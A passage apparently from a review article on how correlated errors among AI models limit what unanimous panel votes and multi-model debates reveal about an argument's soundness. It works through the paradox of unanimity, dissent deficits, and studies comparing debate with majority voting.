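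A value of ρ doesn't settle how accurate a majority will be. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, give an example with three advisers who are each right 70% of the time. All three are right on half the questions, exactly two on 30%, and none on the remaining 20%. The correlation is about 0.52, yet the majority is right 80% of the time, slightly more than the 78.4% for independent advisers. But Kaniovski (2008) proved that enlarging a positively correlated jury can make it less accurate up to a certain size and more accurate beyond it. When some pairs are more alike than others, no single value of ρ describes the group, so *Bridging Dependence* (2026) derives its guarantee from the most correlated pair instead.

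### One misconception in ten arguments

Now suppose that a shared misconception leads all five models on the panel to the wrong verdict on 10% of arguments. For instance, they might all believe a false version of a theorem, and so approve flawed proofs that use it and reject sound proofs that contradict it. On the other 90% of arguments, they err independently. To remain 80% accurate overall, each model must be right on 8/9 of those, because 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8. Testing the models one at a time would therefore show the same accuracy as before.

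A sound argument gets five approvals only if the misconception doesn't apply and all five models judge it correctly:

0.9 × (8/9)⁵ = 0.499.

A flawed argument gets five approvals if the misconception applies, or if five independent mistakes happen to coincide:

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)⁵ = 0.100.

Nearly all of this second figure comes from the misconception, since coincidence adds less than 0.00002. With even prior odds, the probability that a unanimously approved argument is sound is 0.499 / (0.499 + 0.100), or about 83%. When the models' errors were independent, it was 99.9%, so the misconception raises the chance of a mistake from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 6.

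With twenty models, the probability of unanimous approval is 0.9 × (8/9)²⁰ = 0.085 for a sound argument and still 0.100 for a flawed one. The probability that a unanimously approved argument is sound is therefore 0.085 / 0.185, or about 46%, which is lower than before the models voted. This probability starts to fall with the third approval, when it drops slightly from the 86% reached after two. From the nineteenth approval onwards, the argument is more likely to be flawed than sound.

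Here, a unanimous vote from a larger panel is weaker evidence that an argument is sound. Each additional model might misjudge a sound argument, so fewer sound arguments are approved unanimously as the panel grows. Flawed arguments that rely on the shared misconception still pass at any panel size, so they make up a growing share of the unanimous approvals.

Calculating the effective number of voters would not have revealed this. In the example ρ is 4/9, so five models count as 1.8 voters and twenty as 2.1. Treating their unanimous votes as 1.8 and 2.1 independent approvals gives 92% and 95%, but the true figures are 83% and 46%. The formula describes how much the vote share varies over many arguments, so it is useful for showing that paying for more models adds little, but it is a poor way to interpret a unanimous vote.

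The 10% is an assumption, and nobody knows the right figure for a new kind of argument. But even 1% has a large effect. If overall accuracy is still 80%, five approvals give 97% and twenty give 58%.

### The paradox of unanimity

This general effect is called the paradox of unanimity. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) analysed it in *Too good to be true*, using examples such as a police line-up. From earlier experiments, they estimated that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They supposed that one line-up in a hundred is biased, perhaps because the suspect looks conspicuous, and that witnesses in a biased line-up pick the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt. If the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% after three unanimous identifications, then falls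 as more witnesses agree. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule in the Talmud under which the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict. The court had 23 judges in ordinary capital cases. In the line-up model, the probability of guilt after 23 unanimous identifications is barely above one half. Gunn and colleagues caution that the exact curves are unlikely to be right because real judges talk to each other.

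In the line-up example, confidence falls towards the starting 50%, because a biased line-up gives the same result whether the suspect is guilty or innocent. In the misconception example, it falls towards zero, because the misconception reverses the correct verdict. An AI panel could fail in either way. Models that don't notice a missing convergence proof, for example, will approve sound and flawed arguments alike, which is the line-up failure. The table compares the two failures, assuming even prior odds and that every model is right 80% of the time overall.

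| Unanimous approvals | Independent errors | On 10% of arguments, every verdict is wrong | On 10% of arguments, every model approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 77% |
| 2 | 94% | 86% | 85% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 83% | 82% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 73% | 71% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 46% | 55% |

For a panel of five, the kind of failure hardly matters. Both come out at a little over 80%.

Shared error can limit how far confidence rises with agreement without making it fall, as in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004). The jurors interpret the same evidence independently, each with a better than even chance of reading it as an ideal observer would. Sometimes the evidence is misleading, as when the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. If the first ten jurors wrongly acquit a guilty defendant, the eleventh will probably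 acquit too, which violates Condorcet's independence condition. As the jury grows, the probability that its majority is right approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading. If evidence is misleading 10% of the time and the prior odds are even, a unanimous jury of ten million supports at most 90% confidence.

The examples differ in how readily people agree when they are wrong. The jurors in this example are no more likely to agree about misleading evidence than about good evidence, so unanimity doesn't suggest that something has gone wrong. In the line-up and misconception examples, failure produces more agreement than success does, which is why confidence falls. How far it falls depends on how accurate the models are. If they were right 99% of the time whenever the misconception didn't apply, five approvals would give about 90% confidence and twenty would give 88%. The decline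 is therefore mostly a problem for large panels of mediocre models, but confidence can't rise much above 90% even with excellent ones.

A written proof, unlike courtroom evidence, contains everything needed to decide whether it is valid, so an ideal reader would never be misled. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, mathematicians voting on a conjecture can all fail to recognise a truth that logic fully determines. We can restore independence by considering the misconception cases separately, but in those cases each model is right less than 50% of the time, so the competence assumption fails. The encyclopedia describes this as a general tension, since the details that make independence plausible tend to make competence implausible. In the running example, a majority of five is right 89% of the time, and no panel can exceed 90%.

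### When nobody dissents

In this example, the majority verdict of twenty models is right about 90% of the time, but their unanimous approval is right less than half the time. Both figures can hold because most panels of twenty disagree to some extent, and when they do, the majority is nearly always right. With five models, a vote of four to one in favour gives a 99.8% probability that the argument is sound, while five to nothing gives 83%, because the dissenting vote rules out a misconception that fools every model. The size of this gap depends on the assumption that the misconception fools every model. If it fools each model 95% of the time, the gap is smaller, with four to one giving 94% and five to nothing giving 86%.

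The dissenting model's objection still deserves attention, because it can include a reason, while the calculation uses only votes. If the objection identifies a line that assumes convergence, anyone can check that line, and the other four approvals are then very weak evidence that the argument is correct.

People may nevertheless find a split panel less reassuring than they should. Sasahara and colleagues calculated how often independent advisers visibly disagree, which they define as at least two votes on each side. For K advisers who are each right with probability p and wrong with probability q, the probability is

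1 − qᴷ⁻¹(Kp + q) − pᴷ⁻¹(Kq + p).

The subtracted terms cover the cases in which at most one adviser is wrong or at most one is right. With twenty advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but at least two advisers dissent on about 61% of questions. At 80% accuracy, at least two dissent on about 93%.

If a panel rarely splits, its models may therefore share a bias. Sasahara and colleagues call this shortfall in disagreement a dissent deficit. In the running example, twenty independent models with 80% accuracy would all accept or all reject about 1% of arguments, compared with about 19% when they share the misconception. For five models, the figures are 33% and 60%. Someone who has estimated the models' accuracy elsewhere can check a batch of new arguments for this excess unanimity without knowing which arguments are sound.

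The pattern has other possible causes, and easy questions are the most likely. Sasahara and colleagues compared two sets of questions for fourteen independent advisers with an average accuracy of 70%. If every question is equally hard, the panel splits on 95% of them. If the advisers are right 51% of the time on half the questions and 89% on the other half, it splits on only 73%, even though the advisers are still independent. The comparison is fair only between arguments of similar difficulty. Correlation doesn't always reduce dissent either. Sasahara and colleagues also constructed a panel of four with a correlation of about 0.37 that splits 40% of the time, compared with 26% for an independent panel.

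The check also doesn't show which side is right. This matters most for self-consistency, where all the votes come from one model. Repeated answers to the same prompt can be independent draws, so the formula for visible dissent holds exactly, but it gives the same result when p and q are swapped. Over twenty samples, a model that misjudges a particular proof 90% of the time will show as much disagreement as one that judges it correctly 90% of the time, so a healthy amount of dissent doesn't protect against a misconception.

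### Testing the panel on known flaws

A more direct approach is to test the panel as a whole instead of modelling its voters. The tester gives the panel arguments already known to be sound or flawed, including some with flaws the tester planted, and measures how often it unanimously approves each kind. Dividing the approval rate for sound arguments by the rate for flawed ones gives the likelihood ratio, the factor by which a unanimous approval should multiply the odds that a new argument is sound.

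Suppose a panel unanimously approves 34 of 40 sound arguments (85%) and 12 of 40 flawed ones (30%). Unanimous approval is then about 2.8 times as likely for a sound argument as for a flawed one, so it raises the probability that an argument is sound from 50% to 74%, or from 20% to 41%. Dissent is more informative. At least one model objects to 6 of the sound arguments and 28 of the flawed ones, a ratio of about 0.21, so any dissent lowers the probability from 50% to 18%.

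This method doesn't require the models to be independent, because the counts already reflect any correlation between them. In the running example, the tester would expect five models to approve about 20 of 40 sound arguments and 4 of 40 flawed ones. That gives a ratio of 5 and a probability of 83%, the same answer as before, and the tester doesn't need to know that a misconception exists. But the ratio applies only to the panel and the way of asking that were tested, so a test of five models doesn't show how to interpret agreement among twenty. Small tests also leave a lot of uncertainty. With 40 arguments of each kind, the 2.8 could plausibly be anything from about 1.7 to 4.6, and the 74% anything from 63% to 82%.

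Kohli did something similar for simpler judgments. Nine models classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and matched the key on 90.9% of those. Independent judges of similar accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts, instead of 9.1%.

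The main weakness is that planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Someone who deletes a lemma or reverses an inequality leaves an argument whose parts no longer fit together, while a natural flaw is there because it looked right to a competent author. A tester who shares the models' misconception can't plant it deliberately, and if a language model writes the flawed arguments, it will mostly write errors that language models recognise. Suppose the panel above approves 30% of arguments with planted flaws but would approve 60% of those with natural ones. The true ratio is then about 1.4, and unanimous approval raises a probability of 50% to only 59%.

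Errors from real papers are a better test, such as the faulty definition of stability in the earlier version of the prover-estimator paper. But they are scarcer, and the corrections may be in a model's training data. Somebody also eventually noticed these errors, so even a test made up entirely of them probably makes a panel look somewhat better than it is. Building a test from philosophical arguments is harder still, because experts often disagree about which ones are flawed.

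## How often different models make the same mistake

The running example assumes that a shared misconception fools every model on 10% of arguments. Researchers can measure how much models' mistakes really overlap before any debate by giving many models the same questions, marking the answers against a key, and comparing the mistakes. Nearly all of these questions have fixed answers, such as numbers or multiple-choice options, so the results apply only indirectly to theoretical arguments.

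### When both models are wrong

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used the published answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. They also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. Two accurate models agree most of the time because both are right, so for the multiple-choice questions Kim and colleagues looked only at those that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two picked the same wrong option.

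When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question has three wrong options, so random picks among them would match a third of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

Matching more often than random picking would predict is only weak evidence of shared bias, because question writers make some wrong options tempting, and two models can choose the same one without having any unusual bias in common. Differences between pairs are more informative. On the Hugging Face questions, a shared developer added 6.6 percentage points to a pair's rate, and a shared base architecture added 7.6. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13.5 points more often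 than two average ones. Using different companies' models therefore removes fairly little of the overlap if all the models are accurate. Some of the accuracy effect may come from the questions, since the ones that strong models still miss probably have more very tempting options and answer-key mistakes than usual.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found more similar mistakes among more capable models. Their measure uses all the questions and subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

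κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models give the same answer. Expected agreement is what that probability would be if the models kept the same accuracy but answered independently and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. For example, two models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions have an expected agreement of 81.3% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 1/3). If they actually agree on 90%, κ is (0.9 − 0.813)/(1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its band. κ was higher in the more accurate bands.

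Shared mistakes also affect AI judges. A judge that marks answers against its own will accept a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially related ones. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the same questions (51% to 41%). After controlling for accuracy, Goel and colleagues still found that all nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. In a judged debate, a debater that shares the judge's mistakes might therefore start with an advantage.

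### Panels of nine and fifteen

In Kohli's study, nine judges labelled how pairs of sentences relate. Together they were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs (5.1%), while independent judges with the same error rates would have produced fewer than one such case. Kohli's counts imply that the nine chose the same wrong label on 29 of the 51 pairs and split between the two wrong labels on the other 22.

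Everyone does worse on hard questions, which could cause some of this overlap without any shared bias. To check, Kohli simulated independent judges whose error rates depended on how much people had disagreed about each pair. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time, and the real one 72%. Difficulty accounted for only 7% to 14% of the shortfall, depending on how finely Kohli divided the pairs by difficulty. People labelling the same pairs were also much more independent than the models, with a corresponding figure of 5.79 compared with 2.18. The models shared a tendency to answer "contradiction", which made up about half of their wrong labels when all nine were wrong but was the correct label for only 16.5% of all pairs. They may apply that word more broadly than people do.

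Voting hardly helped these judges. The panel beat its best member by 0.2 points on the main dataset and lost to it by 6.5 and 2.5 points on two others. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for 15 models on 305 four-option legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote scored 0.843, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. For 98.4% of the questions, though, at least one model chose the right answer.

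The vote counted weak models equally with strong ones, which put it at a disadvantage. It still beat a typical model by about ten percentage points, since the 15 models had an average accuracy of about 0.75. That makes the vote useful to anyone who doesn't know in advance which model is best. But weak models alone don't explain the result, because 15 models with that average accuracy would have produced a correct majority about 98% of the time if their errors had been independent.

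There were only five questions that all 15 models got wrong, and some of those were unfair. One referred to a document that the models had not received, one was ambiguous, and one depended on a doctrine that lawyers dispute. The correct answers to the other two were "both" and "none". When every model gets a question wrong, the cause can therefore be a bad question as well as a shared misconception.

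### A formula for unanimous error

In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) is more optimistic about voting. Liu tested a panel of four models from different developers: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, the panel's most common answer was right 70% of the time, compared with 43% for a vote over 32 answers from one model. Liu attributes the gain to less correlated errors, but accepts that a panel of very unequal models may still do worse than its strongest member.

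Liu also derived a formula for unanimous error, the case in which every model on a panel gives the same wrong answer. No method that relies on disagreement can catch this error, so Liu calls its rate the shared-error floor. It depends on the number of models, M, and three quantities measured on questions with known answers:

- **a**, the models' average accuracy
- **ρ**, their error correlation
- **s**, the probability that a model that is wrong gives the most popular wrong answer.

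With k = 1/ρ − 1, the rate of unanimous error is

sᴹ × (1 − a)k/k × ((1 − a)k + 1)/(k + 1) × … × ((1 − a)k + M − 1)/(k + M − 1).

The product of the fractions is the probability that all M models are wrong. Each fraction is the probability that one more model is wrong, given that all the previous ones were. The factor sᴹ is the probability that, if they are all wrong, they all give the popular wrong answer. The fractions are based on the assumption that questions vary smoothly in difficulty, by just enough to produce the measured ρ.

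For four models with a = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, k is 1 and the fractions are 0.2, 0.6, 0.73 and 0.8. Their product is 0.07, so all four models are wrong 7% of the time, compared with 0.16% if their errors were independent. If 80% of wrong answers are the popular one, s⁴ is 0.41 and all four models give that answer 2.9% of the time. If only half are, all four give it 0.4% of the time.

On some tests, the models had several popular wrong answers, so Liu replaced sᴹ with a sum of such terms, one for each of those answers. This lowered the prediction for MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, from 41% to 15.5%. The table gives the results.

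| Test | Questions | Same wrong answer from all four | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (competition mathematics) | 60 | 0% | 1.1% and 1.6% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 674 | 4.0% | 2.2% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 198 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 1,000 | 14.3% | 15.5% |

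Liu describes the rate of shared mistakes as near zero on competition mathematics and higher on science. The AIME and MATH-500 results fit this, but the rate is higher on OlympiadBench than on GPQA, a science benchmark. The AIME result is also imprecise, because a true rate of nearly 5% could produce no cases in 60 problems.

Part of the difference between subjects comes from the form of the answer. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so two models that make different mistakes will rarely reach the same wrong answer. On GPQA, the models shared conventions and assumptions. In one physics problem, all four set up the calculation the same way and got 2,500 revolutions, while the answer key has 3,536. Liu inspected the six GPQA cases and found that two were marking errors in which the panel was right, leaving four (2.0%). In one of those four, the panel gave an energy per mole and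 the key gave it per gram, which is a mismatch of units more than a scientific misconception.

Liu says wrong answers coincide on MMLU-Pro because of its ten answer options. Chance can't be the main reason, since four models picking at random among nine wrong options would all match only once in 729 times. The options probably matter more because they show every model the same tempting wrong answers. The panel also made many mistakes, and its vote was right on only 46% of questions. That figure is suspiciously low, since Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured 85% on a sample of MMLU-Pro for Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of Liu's four models. Liu's marking may have rejected many correct answers, in which case some of the 14.3% is agreement on correct answers.

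If a panel seldom agrees, even a few unanimous errors can make its unanimous answers unreliable. Liu's panel was unanimous on only about 26 of the 198 GPQA questions, so the six apparent errors were 23% of its unanimous answers, or 15% not counting the two marking errors. On MATH-500, it was unanimous on 85% of problems and right on 99.5% of those.

### What pairwise correlation misses

Chen proved that for three or more models, accuracy and pairwise correlation do not determine how often all of them are wrong. In the running example, the models have a = 0.8 and ρ = 4/9, and s = 1 because only two verdicts are possible. Liu's formula gives a unanimous error rate of 4.8% for five models and 1.2% for twenty. The true rate is 10% in both cases, because the misconception leads every model to the wrong verdict.

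Correlations between pairs of models may understate how often a larger group all fails on the same problem. Chen gave 330 MATH-500 problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and every model missed the same 17 problems (5.2%). A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. Its predictions were right for pairs but fell further short as the group grew. Seventeen problems is a small number, and a few could have faulty answer keys, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The result is still a good reason to be wary of extrapolating from pairs.

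Chen also asked the same 79 GPQA questions in two formats. With multiple-choice options, every question was answered correctly by at least one model. Without them, all the models got the same ten questions wrong (12.7%), according to a panel of five AI judges. This can be consistent with Liu's explanation that more options produce more shared errors, because the two count different things. Chen counts questions that all the models get wrong, even if their answers differ, while Liu counts only those on which they give the same wrong answer. With options, some model in a large group will often guess right, and the rest have only a few wrong answers to choose from. Taking the options away removes these lucky guesses and allows the wrong answers to vary more.

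### Picking models that fail differently

Different models' mistakes overlap less than those of copies of one model. Liu measured an average ρ of 0.68 between repeated answers from a single model, 0.52 between models of the same family, and 0.47 between models from different families. The difference between the last two figures is small, and the benefit of using different families may be even smaller.

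Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied 15 open-weight models judging claims true or false, which is close to asking whether an argument holds. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, they both accept the same false claim at the rate

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If both models have error rates of 25%, reducing the correlation ρ between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the chance that both are wrong from 13.0% to 11.1%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 and reducing both error rates to 20% lowers it to 9.8%. A more accurate second model can therefore be better than one whose errors are less correlated with the first model's.

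Gorbett and colleagues used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. They observed that drop in ρ when they paired models from different families instead of the same family, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. The tester asks about a claim and its opposite separately, for example whether 61 is less than 72 and then whether it is greater. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. But the test can't distinguish two models that both accept the false claim and reject the true one from two models that are right. A panel of models that accepts a false theorem would therefore pass as long as it also rejected the theorem's negation.

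Choosing models by how they write may work better than choosing them by company. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts by compressing them, since two texts with a similar structure take up less space when compressed together. The same models then answered ten sets of unrelated questions. On every set, pairs with less similar responses tended to share fewer wrong answers, after an adjustment for how tempting each wrong option was, measured by how often other models chose it. The relationship was modest. Under majority vote, five-model panels chosen for diversity gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for random panels of equal ability.

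### Where the overlap comes from

Models from different companies could share errors because they learned from the same text, because some learned from other models' output, or because the companies trained them towards similar human preferences. To separate these causes, researchers would need to train models that differ in only one of these respects, and none of these studies did. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) lists several possible causes of the shared errors it found among AI judges and concludes that its data are not enough to distinguish them.

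Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 picked the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. Such a close match suggests that the models share an origin or that one learned from the other. But training on another model's output probably isn't the whole explanation for shared mistakes, because the errors of ordinary pairs from different developers also overlap. Goel and colleagues found that errors became more alike as models became more capable, particularly among instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training to follow requests. This fits the idea that later training makes models more similar, though human preferences are only part of that training. Using a different architecture, Mamba, did not appear to be enough to make errors diverge. Tieman and Markou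 suspect that training data, architectures and learning from other models' output all contribute, but they present this as intuition.

The way models are tested can also lead them to make the same mistake. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, shuffled the options on GPQA questions and found that part of a model's apparent confidence came from where an option appeared. Models that favor the same position would then agree on some questions because of the order of the options. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) examined four systems that searched company filings for loan conditions. All four found nothing in 220 filings, but outside models that read the full text found a condition in 16 of them. Every miss came from rules the four systems shared about which passages to read and what to record. Models from four companies would likewise all miss the mistake in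 the square-root proof if they were prompted to check only its algebra, because the mistake is not in the algebra.

### From fixed answers to arguments

Different models' errors still overlap somewhat when the questions aren't multiple choice. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied rough numerical estimates and found a correlation of about 0.59 between the errors of different models, compared with 0.91 for repeated answers from the same model. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answer key as possibly wrong, and removing those answers made little difference.

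Shared error is harder to establish when experts disagree about the answers. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models and two people diagnosed what had gone wrong for pupils in 100 mathematics tutoring conversations. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with one another, but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the verdict the two people reached together. The paper presents this gap as a sign of shared bias. But the two people had scored only about 0.59 with each other before they discussed the cases, so the models matched the human verdict roughly as well as the people had matched each other. The same difficulty arises with philosophical arguments, which often have no agreed verdict to compare with.

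Models also look more reliable on fixed-answer tests than they are when they write out their answers. The models in Manrique and colleagues' study scored up to 0.905 on multiple-choice questions, but none exceeded 0.45 for factual correctness in free text, although the two scales aren't directly comparable. The models ranked in almost the same order in both formats, so multiple-choice tests may still help to choose models for a panel.

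For theoretical arguments, it matters most whether models are asked for a verdict or for the reason behind it. "Is this proof valid?" has only one wrong answer, so models that are wrong must agree, and s is 1. Voting works well on AIME answers because the errors are scattered, but errors can't scatter on a yes-or-no question. Five models that overlook the missing convergence proof, each for a different reason, will all say that the argument is valid. If they are asked "Which step fails, and why?", models that are wrong can give different answers.

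None of these studies measured how often models overlook the same flaw in a written argument. To measure this, researchers would have to give models many arguments with known flaws and record which flaws each model reports. They would also have to decide when two differently worded objections are the same, and Goel and colleagues point out that good similarity measures for free text do not yet exist.

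## Experiments in which models debate each other and then vote

The models never saw each other's answers in any of these measurements. In a peer debate, they read each other's reasoning before the final vote, so a correct objection can spread or disappear. Almost all the debate experiments again use questions with fixed answers, so they show more about how discussion changes a vote than about how well models examine an argument.

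### Debate against a vote of equal cost

In 2023, Du and colleagues showed that debate was more accurate than a single step-by-step answer from the same model. The gain could have come from the discussion or just from the extra answers. Three models that each answer and then revise once produce six answers, and a vote over six separate answers would usually beat a single answer too. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 test by Huang and colleagues, who compared debate with self-consistency, a vote over separate answers from one model. When self-consistency was given as many answers as a debate with three models and two rounds, debate did no better on school mathematics. *Think More or Read More?* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) cites Smit and colleagues (2024) for a similar finding, that debate doesn't consistently beat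 self-consistency once its cost is taken into account.

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) measured the contributions of debate and voting separately. Five copies of a model answered seven sets of questions. Choi and colleagues took a majority vote on the first answers, then let the copies debate for up to five rounds and took the vote again. With Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy was 72.1% for a single copy, 76.9% for the vote on first answers, and 73.8% for the best form of debate. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%. The vote on first answers also took much less computation, because it needed no revisions.

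Qwen's entire gap between voting and debate came from simple arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the debate 76%. On the other six sets, the vote averaged 73.2% and the debate 73.4%. Llama's vote stays about two points ahead even without arithmetic. The results are good evidence that voting accounts for most of debate's advantage over a single answer, but weaker evidence that discussion lowers accuracy.

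Other comparisons also found a difference close to zero between debate and voting. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), a study of small models, compared three debaters over three rounds with a vote over nine separate answers. Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 points on three tests, but it had no advantage over the nine-answer vote on any of them and lost to it by 2.3 points on common-sense questions. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* reports a slight average lead for debate, with many individual wins and losses that cancel out. In Li, Duan and colleagues' *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), a debate with six answers beat a vote over five by 0.5 to 1.3 points on text questions for four of five models, and trailed by 0.2 points for the other.

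*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) reports the least favourable results. Ten copies of one model answered each question, revised their answers twice and then voted. In the debate condition, each copy read the other nine copies' answers before revising. In one control, each copy revised alone. In another, it read solutions to unrelated problems. The questions came from GSM-Hard, a set of school mathematics problems with awkwardly large numbers, and from a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in subjects such as formal logic and college physics.

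| Test | Model | Debate | Revising alone | Reading unrelated solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| GSM-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
| GSM-Hard | Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| Multiple choice | Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Multiple choice | Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Multiple choice | Llama 3.1 8B | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |

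Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens (words or pieces of words) as revising alone, and its accuracy was equal or lower. The accuracy differences for Llama are not statistically significant. Most of the extra tokens were input. On GSM-Hard, Qwen generated about 2,400 tokens per problem in either condition, but processed 15,800 input tokens in the debate and 3,100 when it worked alone.

Bertalanič and Fortuna's set-up put debate at a disadvantage by restricting length. They cut each peer's reasoning to 140 tokens, roughly a hundred words, and on GSM-Hard the models could write only 350 tokens a turn. An explanation of why step 3 of the square-root proof fails would fit within that limit, but a full proof often would not.

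Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour), which are far weaker than today's best models. Choi and colleagues also tried a 32-billion-parameter model on two tests and again found that debate and voting performed about equally well. Wunderlich and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model, and Li, Duan and colleagues included GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from 2024.

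### The martingale theorem

Choi and colleagues also proposed a mathematical explanation for these results. Their model works as if each debater had an urn of marbles, with each colour standing for an answer. The debater picks an answer with probability equal to that colour's share of the marbles. It then adds one marble of the matching colour for each debater's answer, including its own.

Suppose each of five debaters has an urn with six marbles for the right answer and four for a wrong one, and answers by drawing a marble at random. Each is right 60% of the time, so on average three of the five answers are right. If each debater then adds one marble to their urn for every answer given, three right answers leave nine right marbles out of 15, which is still 60%. Four right answers raise the share to 67%, and two lower it to 53%. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the share stays at exactly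 60%.

By the theorem, a debater's belief in the right answer is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present value, if the average belief of the debaters it reads equals its own. Identical copies that all read each other meet this condition. Choi and colleagues extended the result to unequal debaters by tracking a measure of the whole group's belief instead.

The theorem is about individual debaters, and their vote can become less accurate even if each debater's accuracy stays the same. In the example, a vote on the first answers is right 68.3% of the time. After one exchange, every urn has received the same new marbles, so the debaters are more likely to be wrong together. A second vote is then right 67.5% of the time. If the debaters start with 0.6 and 0.4 of a marble instead of six and four, they are much easier to sway, and the second vote's accuracy falls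 to 64.6%.

In the experiments, the average accuracy of the five debaters stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts. However, average accuracy would also stay flat in any other process where corrections and new errors happened to balance.

The theorem's crucial assumption is that debaters count answers and ignore reasons. An objection that nothing before step 3 establishes a limit then carries no more weight than a confused objection to the algebra, because each counts as one answer of "invalid". But the case for debating a theoretical argument rests on the hope that a good objection is easier to recognise than to think of. The theorem assumes debaters can't do this, so it can't be used to test that hope. It is more useful as a baseline, because it implies that debate improves the debaters' average accuracy only if right answers persuade more often than wrong ones.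 For small models on short questions, the experiments suggest that right answers are hardly more persuasive than wrong ones.

### Budgets at which debate wins

Reading other answers can leave a model with fewer tokens for its own reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues studied models that must read and reason within a fixed token limit. Suppose the limit is 3,000 tokens, the question takes 200, and each peer's answer takes 400. With five debaters, each reads 1,600 tokens of other answers and has 1,200 left for its own reasoning. In self-consistency, each attempt has 2,800 left because it doesn't read other answers.

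Nguyen and colleagues worked out when the reading pays for itself. Let p be the accuracy a model would reach with unlimited room, and φ(g) the fraction of p that it reaches with g tokens. If reading peers raises p by Δ, debate can win only when

Δ × φ(g with peers) > p × (φ(g alone) − φ(g with peers)).

If p is 80% and the model reaches 90% of p with 1,200 tokens and all of p with 2,800, Δ must be more than 0.8 × 0.1 / 0.9, or about nine percentage points. Nguyen and colleagues measured Δ directly and found small values, some of them negative.

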